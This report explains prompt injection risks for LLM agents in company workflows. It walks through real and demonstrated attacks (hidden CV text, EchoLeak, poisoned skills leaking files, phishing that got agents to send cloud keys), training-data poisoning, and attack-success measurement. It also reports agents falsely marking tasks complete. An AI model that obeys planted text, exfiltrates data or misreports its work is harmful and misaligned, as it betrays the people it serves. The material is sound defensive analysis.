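# Security risks of using large language models in company workflows, and whether retraining can reduce them

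## How outside text can take control of a language model at work

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces output by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies connect LLMs to email, shared files, source code, customer databases and payment systems so that the models can summarise contracts, sort support tickets and send replies. An LLM that can act through these tools is called an agent. Some of this work is part of sensitive workflows, which are business processes where a leak or a wrong action would cause serious harm, such as handling patient records or payments.

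Much of the text in a company's systems comes from outsiders, including customers' emails, job applicants' CVs and strangers' web pages. An outsider who plants an instruction in such text can sometimes get the LLM to carry it out, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Makers of LLMs try to reduce the risk by retraining their models, and other firms sell tools that operate outside the model. An organisation that wants to use an LLM in a sensitive workflow has to judge how much protection each approach gives.

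### How the text reaches the model

*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on attacks against LLM recruitment tools, reports that LLMs increasingly do the first pass of candidate screening. For example, a developer writes standing instructions for such a tool to compare each CV with the job description and return a score. When a recruiter types a request, the software fetches the CV and may look up a former employer on the web. It then joins the instructions, the request and the fetched text into one long text, the prompt, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The LLM computes the probability of each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the calculation runs again on the longer text.

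An agent runs the LLM in a loop. When the LLM outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the same text and runs the LLM again. A web page the agent fetches therefore ends up in the same text as the developer's instructions.

The people who build such a system want the model to obey only some parts of that sequence. Trusted input is text from the operator or the user, whose instructions the model should follow, while untrusted input is text from anyone else, which the model should only read. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) makes the same distinction for a CV tool, treating the request to assess the candidate as trusted and the CV as untrusted, along with any retrieved document, web page or tool result.

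Model developers use role markers to try to show the model whether a stretch of text comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the operator's text takes priority over the user's and the model should treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same stream as the text they label.

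### Prompt injection and its relatives

The standard example comes from David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, describes a hypothetical recruiting tool that asks an LLM whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the tool to approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that text, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction instead of as data to assess.

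Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to an LLM makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page. The candidate in the example never logs in to the recruiting tool and does not need to know which model it uses.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where an application is likely to retrieve it. Researchers had until then mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat and against code-completion tools. They also described how the text could arrive through a web page that a search brings up, an email sent to an automated assistant, a software library, or a passage that a user copies from a website and pastes into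 a chat. When the Bing assistant was open beside a web page in Microsoft's browser, text on the page that was invisible to human visitors still affected the assistant's answers.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application's own input box. Simon Willison, the programmer and writer who coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, gives an example in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025). A translation app places an instruction to translate into French before whatever the user enters, but a user who enters a demand for a pirate poem may well get the poem. This is harmless because the user has only spoiled their own translation, but direct injection can also expose instructions that the operator meant to keep private.

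A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the resulting action can be as ordinary as approving a candidate, forwarding an email or paying an invoice, which a filter for forbidden subjects would not catch. Willison complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two attacks tend to dismiss injection, because they think a chatbot's offensive answer embarrasses only the company that made the model. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the operator.

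### What happens with real and test CVs

When the NCSC published its example, The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* still described the manipulation of CV tools as possible "at least in theory". Within months, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported on a search of 196,682 real CVs collected by hireEZ, a recruiting software company. One of the study's two detection programs compared the text that a machine extracts from each file with what a person sees on the page. About 1% of the CVs contained hidden text meant to sway a screening system. The share jumped in 2024 and then fell slightly, but the number of such CVs kept rising with the volume of applications.

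More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills or invented experience, placed where only software would find them, and contained no instructions. Explicit commands like the one in the NCSC's example therefore appeared in fewer than about one in a thousand CVs. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as prompt injection, a broader definition than the one above. A hidden list of skills is closer to an old trick for fooling keyword searches.

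Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one added sentence can change how an LLM ranks job candidates in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They gave an LLM ten artificial CVs for an IT support job and asked for a ranking, then added a sentence to one CV that either praised the candidate or instructed the model to rank the candidate first. When the candidates were equally qualified, either sentence moved the altered CV up about four places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, and the CV rose in roughly 85% of rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the praise helped in only 7% of rounds, but the instruction helped in 60%. When half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate up an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2.

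The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it nearly vanished once about eight in ten equally qualified candidates had used it. The results cover one job description and two models whose makers have since released better ones, so they are weak evidence of the rate a company would see with a current product. Still, empty praise worked as well as a command on DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that a defence aimed only at text that looks like a command would miss part of the problem.

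### Why the database cure does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that security engineers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a query that looks up the matching record. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query that the database runs. In the worst cases, the attacker copies or rewrites the whole database. The website's developer makes the same mistake as the maker of the translation app, by joining trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single string.

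Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection in databases. The developer gives the engine a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value. The engine can treat that value only as data. If the visitor enters SQL in a name field, the engine searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds nobody. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack does not help.

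The fix works because a database engine already handles commands and values differently. David C argues that an LLM has no such difference to enforce, because under the surface "there is only ever 'next token'". The recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line enter the same calculation, and both shift the probabilities of what comes next. A developer could not solve this by stopping the CV from influencing the output, since a score that did not depend on the CV would be worthless. The CV has to affect the score in some ways and not in others, and a placeholder in a query cannot specify which.

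David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has. He mentions three lines of research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over text in the data that resembles them, and marking the data for the model. In his view, all three try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Google's security engineers acknowledge, in a passage that Willison quotes, that current LLM architectures "do not provide rigorous separation between constituent parts of a prompt".

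SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites commonly relied on databases but few had protected them. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data. Safer defaults eventually made such attacks rare. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build LLMs into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

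The NCSC's account may be too strong, because models might still learn a distinction that their architecture lacks. Makers train their models to respect role markers, and this training has an effect. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, standard injections against an agent succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one.

Ye and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity at each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to it. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only from the markers. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, and found that the way the text was written overrode its role label. With the correct markers in place, the probe rated the passages of model reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability on average.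 Without any markers, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and the probability that these passages came from the user was only 2%.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues infer that current defences work largely by recognising familiar attacks and much less by tracking where text came from. If they are right, training has made attacks less likely to succeed without reliably separating trusted instructions from outside text, and a low failure rate against known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

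### The confused deputy

David C suggests dropping the comparison with SQL and using the older idea of a confused deputy. This is a program with legitimate powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using those powers on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves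 two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which task.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

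An LLM agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Its power to send email or approve payments comes from the company, but the text that directs how it uses that power may come from anyone. Applying Hardy's remedy inside the model would require the model to keep track of whose wishes each step serves, which it cannot do. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and argues that, unlike the classical confused deputy, they cannot be repaired. Designers can still limit the agent's powers from outside the model.

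The damage an attacker can do through a language model depends on what the company lets the model do. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle procurement, with broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. If the company had used an LLM only to summarise supplier brochures, the attacker could have done no more than distort a summary.

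### Retraining, and who can do it

Training stores what an LLM has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Retraining means any further training that changes those weights to make the model safer. In fine-tuning, developers show the model inputs paired with the outputs they want and adjust the weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the weights are adjusted to make rewarded outputs more probable. To teach resistance to injection, developers might plant an instruction in a document and reward the model for ignoring it and finishing the user's task. Adding a warning to the operator's instructions is not retraining, because it changes only the prompt and not the weights.

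The planted text is an adversarial example, which is an input built to make a model fail. The term is older than chatbots and also covers inputs that make a classifier mislabel something. In work on LLMs at companies, it usually means the text of a prompt injection. Testers use these texts to check whether a model fails, and developers train models on them.

Retraining a model requires access to its weights. Only the maker of a closed model has them, and customers send their text to the maker's servers. Some makers sell a fine-tuning service, but they decide what it permits. OpenAI itself trained the model behind the agent in its Atlas browser, released in October 2025. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) reproduces a statement by OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who said the company had rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions. He still called prompt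 injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". When a maker publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does, anyone with enough computing power and skill can retrain the model. A company that runs such a model can try to fix problems by retraining it, but must test the results itself.

A company considering an LLM for a sensitive workflow therefore first needs to know whether retraining fixes the flaw or only makes known attacks fail more often. While the flaw remains, someone must decide whether to adopt the system at all. David C accepts that an LLM may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is intolerable. The NCSC's August 2026 guidance on agents is interim, with a formal version to follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Thorough testing may also produce attacks that work on other people's systems. Greshake and colleagues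 published all of their attacks to help further research, but whether others should do the same is disputed.

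## Listing what can go wrong in a particular workflow

Designers can limit an agent's powers from outside the model only if they know what those powers are, and an agent can have more of them than anyone intended. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file held 12 keys to outside services, including the company's code host and its Amazon cloud account. On another agent's machine, any program could read the file containing all of that agent's credentials. Retraining the model would not have fixed either problem.

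### Mapping the workflow

A map of a workflow must show what the model reads, who can write to those sources, what secrets the model can see, what it can do, and how data can leave. Suppose a company gives its customer service staff an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads email from outside, searches the company's shared files for answers, and sends routine replies without anyone approving them. The table lists the obvious answers for this assistant beside those a first attempt is likely to miss.

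| Question | Obvious answers | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model read? | The employee's request, the incoming email, files that the search returns | Attachments, older messages quoted below the new one, text that human readers cannot see, notes from earlier sessions |
| Who can write to it? | Staff, and anyone who has the email address | Suppliers and applicants whose documents staff have saved; publishers of add-ons |
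| What secrets can it see? | The mailbox and the files needed for customer service | Every other file its account can open; passwords and keys in its own settings |
| What can it do? | Search files and send replies | Forward attachments, write to new addresses, create sharing links, run on a schedule |
| How can data leave? | In a reply to an outsider | Through images and links in messages, or through web services that the network permits |

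The most reliable way to find out what the model reads is to record the complete prompt during a few ordinary tasks and mark the origin of every passage. The origin is whoever first wrote the passage, regardless of where the software found it. A supplier's contract is still the supplier's text after an employee saves it to the shared drive, and an instruction planted in it could reach the model months later through an unrelated search.

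To find which secrets the assistant can reach, someone can log in with its account and search for payroll records, passwords and board papers. The list of actions also needs testing, because the maker's description may leave out exceptions. Microsoft promised in its documentation for Copilot Cowork, an agent in its Microsoft 365 office software, that the agent would ask permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But the security firm PromptArmor found in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent sent messages to its own user without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

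An assistant that cannot write to strangers may still be able to leak data to them through a message sent to its own user. When a mail program displays an image in the message, it may fetch the image from an outside server, and the web address it requests can contain text that the server's owner can read. A link has the same effect once somebody opens it.

Maiti groups the healthcare agents' exposures into six categories. Five fit the questions above fairly well: credentials, command execution, outbound network access, planted instructions and database access. The other is what Maiti calls configuration drift. The company's agents ran different software versions with inconsistent security controls, so a precaution engineers had taken on one machine could be missing on another. A map likewise goes out of date when somebody adds a tool, a folder or an add-on.

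The company also has to consider the answers together. Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out, and his *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) treats it as the cause of a whole family of leaks. The email assistant has all three from the start. Removing any one of them would stop this kind of leak, but other harms don't require all three. An outsider who can steer the assistant's replies might get it to promise a refund in the company's name, even if the assistant has no access to private data.

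### How each exposure arises

**Staff pasting secrets into outside services.** An employee who wants a summary of a contract can paste it into a public chatbot, which puts the text on the provider's servers. If the employee used a personal account, the company may be unable to check how long the provider keeps the text, have it deleted or find out whether the provider trains on it. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) recounts press reports of a case with no attacker, in which a US official put internal documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's cyber defence body, into a public AI service. The documents were not classified, but the agency had not meant them for such a system. A company that refuses to adopt the email assistant still faces this risk, which may be greater if staff turn to their own tools instead.

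**Retrieval that ignores file permissions.** Search software usually builds an index of file contents, often using an account that can open every file. If the search does not check each result against the permissions of the person asking, a junior employee can receive passages from a payroll file they are not allowed to open.

A search that respects permissions can still expose files if those permissions are too broad. Copilot Cowork can read essentially anything its user can, and PromptArmor's main advice to companies is to remove access that employees do not need. In a large company, years of careless sharing can leave thousands of files open to everyone. Few people would look for them, but an assistant can search them all in seconds. With the email assistant, a customer's message can also trigger a search that runs with the employee's rights, even though the customer has no right to see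 any of the files.

**Leaks caused by indirect injection.** Planted text steers the model into looking up private data and sending it outside the company. The text may be hidden, or it may be an ordinary lie. The data security firm Varonis tried phishing-style emails on an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Cloaked's *Could Your AI Email Agent Be Tricked Into Handing Over AWS Keys* reports that one email supposedly came from a team leader with an urgent fault to fix, and the agent replied to an outside Gmail account with cloud keys, database passwords and server login details.

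Varonis ran the test with two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and also tried a configuration meant to guard against phishing. Bansal reports in *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics* that this configuration did not fully prevent leaks. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

**Hijacked tools.** An attacker can also misuse the agent's tools without taking any data. Someone who controlled the email assistant's replies could send fraudulent payment details to customers from the company's genuine address. Maiti summarises a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider persuaded an agent to keep its rules in an online document that the outsider could edit. Later edits to the document led the agent to try to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

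**Poisoned add-ons and training data.** Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. A skill taken from the internet was written by an outsider, but the agent loads it as guidance to follow. A researcher who found poisoned add-ons and other security flaws in OpenClaw told the technology news site 404 Media, "Don't just install the most popular skill without reading what it does." Reading a skill first is sensible, but it doesn't help when the author has made the harmful part invisible to human readers.

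An attacker can also poison training data by planting examples in material that will later be used for training, so that the model learns to misbehave when a certain phrase or topic comes up. Tests that don't include this trigger will not reveal the problem. Few companies train a model from scratch, but a company that fine-tuned the email assistant on its past correspondence would be training it on text that strangers had written.

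**Company data memorised by a fine-tuned model.** If the fine-tuning examples include a customer's account number, especially one that appears many times, the model may later reproduce it for a user who enters the text that preceded it. The model's weights don't record who was allowed to see which file, and deleting the original file does not change them. Retrieval is safer in this respect because the file stays outside the model, where the company can still restrict or delete it. A cautious company would fine-tune only on data that every user of the resulting model is allowed to see.

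**Agents that overstep with no attacker present.** The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested also caused trouble without any planted instruction. According to Maiti's summary, they turned brief requests into background processes with no end point, used memory without limit, and reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. The testers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The email assistant might similarly answer a whole backlog when an employee meant one message, or report a reply as sent when it was not.

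Retraining may reduce some of these failures, such as a model following instructions planted in its input, but it cannot fix file permissions or stop an employee from pasting a contract into a chatbot.

### What researchers have demonstrated

The best-known leak of this kind, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security firm Aim, told Fortune (2025) that the firm's researchers spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. They found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak data from the text it was processing, without the victim clicking on anything.

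*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack got past several of Microsoft's protections in succession, including a classifier for injection attempts and a filter that removed links. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix in its own product, so customers had nothing to install. The company said that no attacker had reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

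A leak in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, is closer to the customer service example. PromptArmor placed an injection in an email from outside and asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. The assistant sent the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form that the attacker controlled. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (2026), Willison traced the leak to a security rule that let the program load images from a Google domain. The same domain hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a web request. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and quickly issued a fix.

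Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, also leaked data through an address that its designers trusted. It runs commands inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, which blocks most network traffic but allows connections to Anthropic's own service. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a test in which a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a skill file containing hidden text. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account without needing anyone's approval.

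That demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way in a separate test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw to Anthropic before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that the company began updating the virtual machine after PromptArmor published its findings.

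PromptArmor's attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork relied on the unapproved messages described earlier. A poisoned skill led the agent to collect download links for the user's files and put them into a message to that user. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker. The attack needed only five lines in an 81-line skill file and worked in all five trials, which is too few to estimate a general success rate but enough to show that it can be repeated. The agent leaked more documents with Claude Opus 4.7 than when the software chose between that model and a weaker one, because Opus searched more thoroughly for recent work.

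In both Cowork tests, the user first had to upload the attacker's file. EchoLeak and the Superhuman leak required only an email, which anyone can send, so they are more relevant to the customer service assistant.

Aim's researchers told Fortune that EchoLeak came from a basic flaw in the design of LLM agents and had implications beyond Copilot. Later findings in other products support this view. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the security firm Radware had found a way to extract Gmail data from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2025, and Radware saw no sign that attackers had used it. A year later, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) described a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records in Salesforce's sales software. The data left through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses.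 In October, *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a way around the guardrails of an agent called Manus.

The routes out of the system were different in almost every case. Engineers can close each one after somebody reports it, but a company that waits for reports will know only about the routes researchers have already tried.

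### What criminals have done

The clearest case of unauthorised use involves Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025 the company set up an LLM to sort problem reports filed on its public GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the LLM could run commands on the machine that processed the reports. Cline acknowledged in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands on that machine).

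The sorting agent could not change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions of the software and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who took over the agent could leave altered files in that storage for the nightly job to pick up. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. However, staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active.

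On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The release was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. Cline has since stopped using AI for automated sorting, stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared storage, and eliminated long-lived npm tokens. Staff must now test that a credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

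Cline's account explains how an attacker could have obtained the token by prompt injection but does not establish that this attacker did. It is strong evidence that the release was unauthorised, but weaker evidence that a criminal used prompt injection. The case also shows why, if the email assistant can save attachments to a folder, the map should include every other system that reads from that folder, such as one that pays invoices.

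Most of the other evidence comes from firms that sell email security. Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the injections their firm had seen in real attacks were meant to make AI security tools classify a message as harmless. One method, which the firm illustrates with a real email, is to copy text from a legitimate newsletter into a part of the message that the recipient is unlikely to read. Like the hidden skill lists in CVs, this text contains no command. The attackers were trying to get past the email filter, and they still needed a person to fall for the phishing email.

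Counts of hidden text can also mislead. Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters that can conceal an injection, and detections rose sharply on 9 February. The messages behind the rise turned out to be finance-themed phishing that used the same characters to evade filters. An early version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain those characters.

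Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* reports that Google's security researchers, who scan two to three billion web pages a month, found a 32% rise in malicious indirect injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the number of affected pages at the start, we can't tell from this rise how likely an agent is to encounter an injection. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents.

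Confirmed victims are harder to find. The security firm Darktrace reported only a handful as of May in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026). The following month, The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) described hackers using a flaw in Meta's AI to take over sought-after Instagram accounts despite two-factor login. That would be a clear case of criminal harm, but a small blog is weak evidence for it. The true number of victims may also be higher, because a hijacked agent's logs can look normal.

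By the autumn, criminals were writing to email agents directly. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, posed as messages from their company's founders or chief executives, and asked for payment of an invoice of about $88,000. They offered a discount that was about to expire and included a made-up chain of earlier replies, along with an instruction, invisible to the recipient, for any AI agent that read the email. The campaign shows that criminals have tried this, but not that any agent paid. The fraud could still work on a person if the hidden text failed, so the senders risked little by adding it.

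## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Whether the customer service assistant could safely read emails like those fraudulent invoices depends partly on how often its model would obey the hidden text. Model makers and security firms estimate this by running their own attacks on the models, but the published rates depend heavily on the test method. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 alone, VentureBeat reported attack success rates from zero to 78.6%, varying with the kind of task and the number of attempts.

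### The parts of an attack test

A tester gives the model an ordinary user task, such as answering a customer's question about a late delivery. The tester then plants text in the material the model must read. This text is what an attacker might write to achieve a particular goal, such as making the assistant email a customer's account number to an outside address. The tester puts a made-up account number in the shared files for the assistant to find. The test also needs a success check, such as a short program that searches the outgoing mail for that number.

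The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. If attacks expose the account number in 3 of 100 cases, the ASR is 3%.

Mistakes in any of these parts can distort the rate. If the model never opens the file that contains the planted text, the attack fails and the model seems to have resisted it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a web browsing test that avoids this problem by using only cases in which the model is certain to see the attack. A careless success check can cause the opposite error by counting attacks that only fooled the scoring program. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their attacks by hand for this reason in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

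The attacker's goal also affects how hard the test is. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes running each planted text against many conversations, each with its own private information. The attacker doesn't know in advance what a conversation contains, so the text has to work whatever the user has said. Google considers this harder than provoking a generic bad answer. The test also better matches the situation of a stranger who writes to a company without knowing what is in its files.

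A low ASR is not very useful if the model no longer does its job. An assistant that refused to read any outside email, for example, would have an ASR of zero. Testers therefore also need to run the same tasks without an attack to measure over-refusal, which occurs when a model refuses legitimate work because it mistakes that work for an attack.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker whose first email fails can send another, so ASR@k measures the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the rate for a single attempt.

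Repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, much more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 still did better than competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attack success rates reached 92%.

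If every attempt had the same chance p of success, regardless of the test case or earlier attempts, the chance that all k attempts fail would be (1 − p)^k, so ASR@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p set to the single-attempt rate of 4.7%, this formula gives about 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured 33.6%, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

The calculation goes wrong because some test cases are easier to attack than others. A few attempts often break an easy case, and further successes on it do not raise ASR@k because the case already counts as broken. More attempts on a hard case may all fail.

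A simple mixture reproduces the measured figures almost exactly. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the rest, single attempts would succeed 4.7% of the time, ten attempts would break 34% of the cases, and a hundred would break 63%. An equal chance of success in every case would not produce this pattern, but other mixtures would fit the three figures just as well. A better attack might also succeed in cases where these attacks failed.

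Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show the clustering directly, because the company reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. All the successes occurred in one scenario, where roughly 15 of the 200 attempts worked. If the same number of successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

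The corresponding test on coding tasks had almost the same share of successful attempts, 0.56%, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. From the two averages alone, a company could not tell that keeping the model away from one kind of task would remove most of the measured risk for screen control but not for coding.

Low rates also add up when an agent handles a lot of outside text. If the customer service assistant received 120 malicious emails a year, and each had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 21%, again assuming independence. The risk would be higher if the emails all exploited a weak case, and lower if they all tried something the model handles well.

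### Static and adaptive tests

A static attack is fixed in advance, so testers can run the same text against every model and compare the results. Gray Swan's newer test of indirect injection uses static attacks. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built it with government institutes in the UK and the US and several model developers. In 28 scenarios, contestants looked for attacks that could make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or transfer money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

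On this test, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 2.0% is not directly comparable to the 63% for Opus 4.5, which came from an older test that allowed 100 attempts. Even so, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded more than twice as often as a series of 15 did against Opus 5, and improvement in the models probably accounts for much of that difference.

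Static tests lose their value as models improve. Anthropic has stopped using an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Once attacks become public, developers can also train on them, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its test cases private for this reason.

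In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence by trying some texts, seeing which come closest to the goal, and using those results to choose the next attempts. Nasr and colleagues used both LLMs and people as attackers, including more than 500 participants in a contest. They assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. This is a normal assumption in security research, where a defence that depends on secrecy counts as weak. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested, although the success rates originally reported for the majority of these defences were near zero.

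A low attack success rate can go out of date within months, as results for Claude on coding tasks show. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. By July, Anthropic reported that 7.0% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding test when the model reasoned at length before acting, and 17.4% when it did not. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios are more likely to explain the increase than a weaker model.

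An attack labelled "adaptive" may have adapted to the test tasks but not to the model being tested. For its July coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan. Shade had practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against new ones, including Opus 5. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 might succeed more often than the 0.56% reported.

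Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about a company's own files and instructions, which outsiders cannot easily copy. It is less persuasive about the model, because anyone can buy access to a commercial model and practise on it without the target company noticing.

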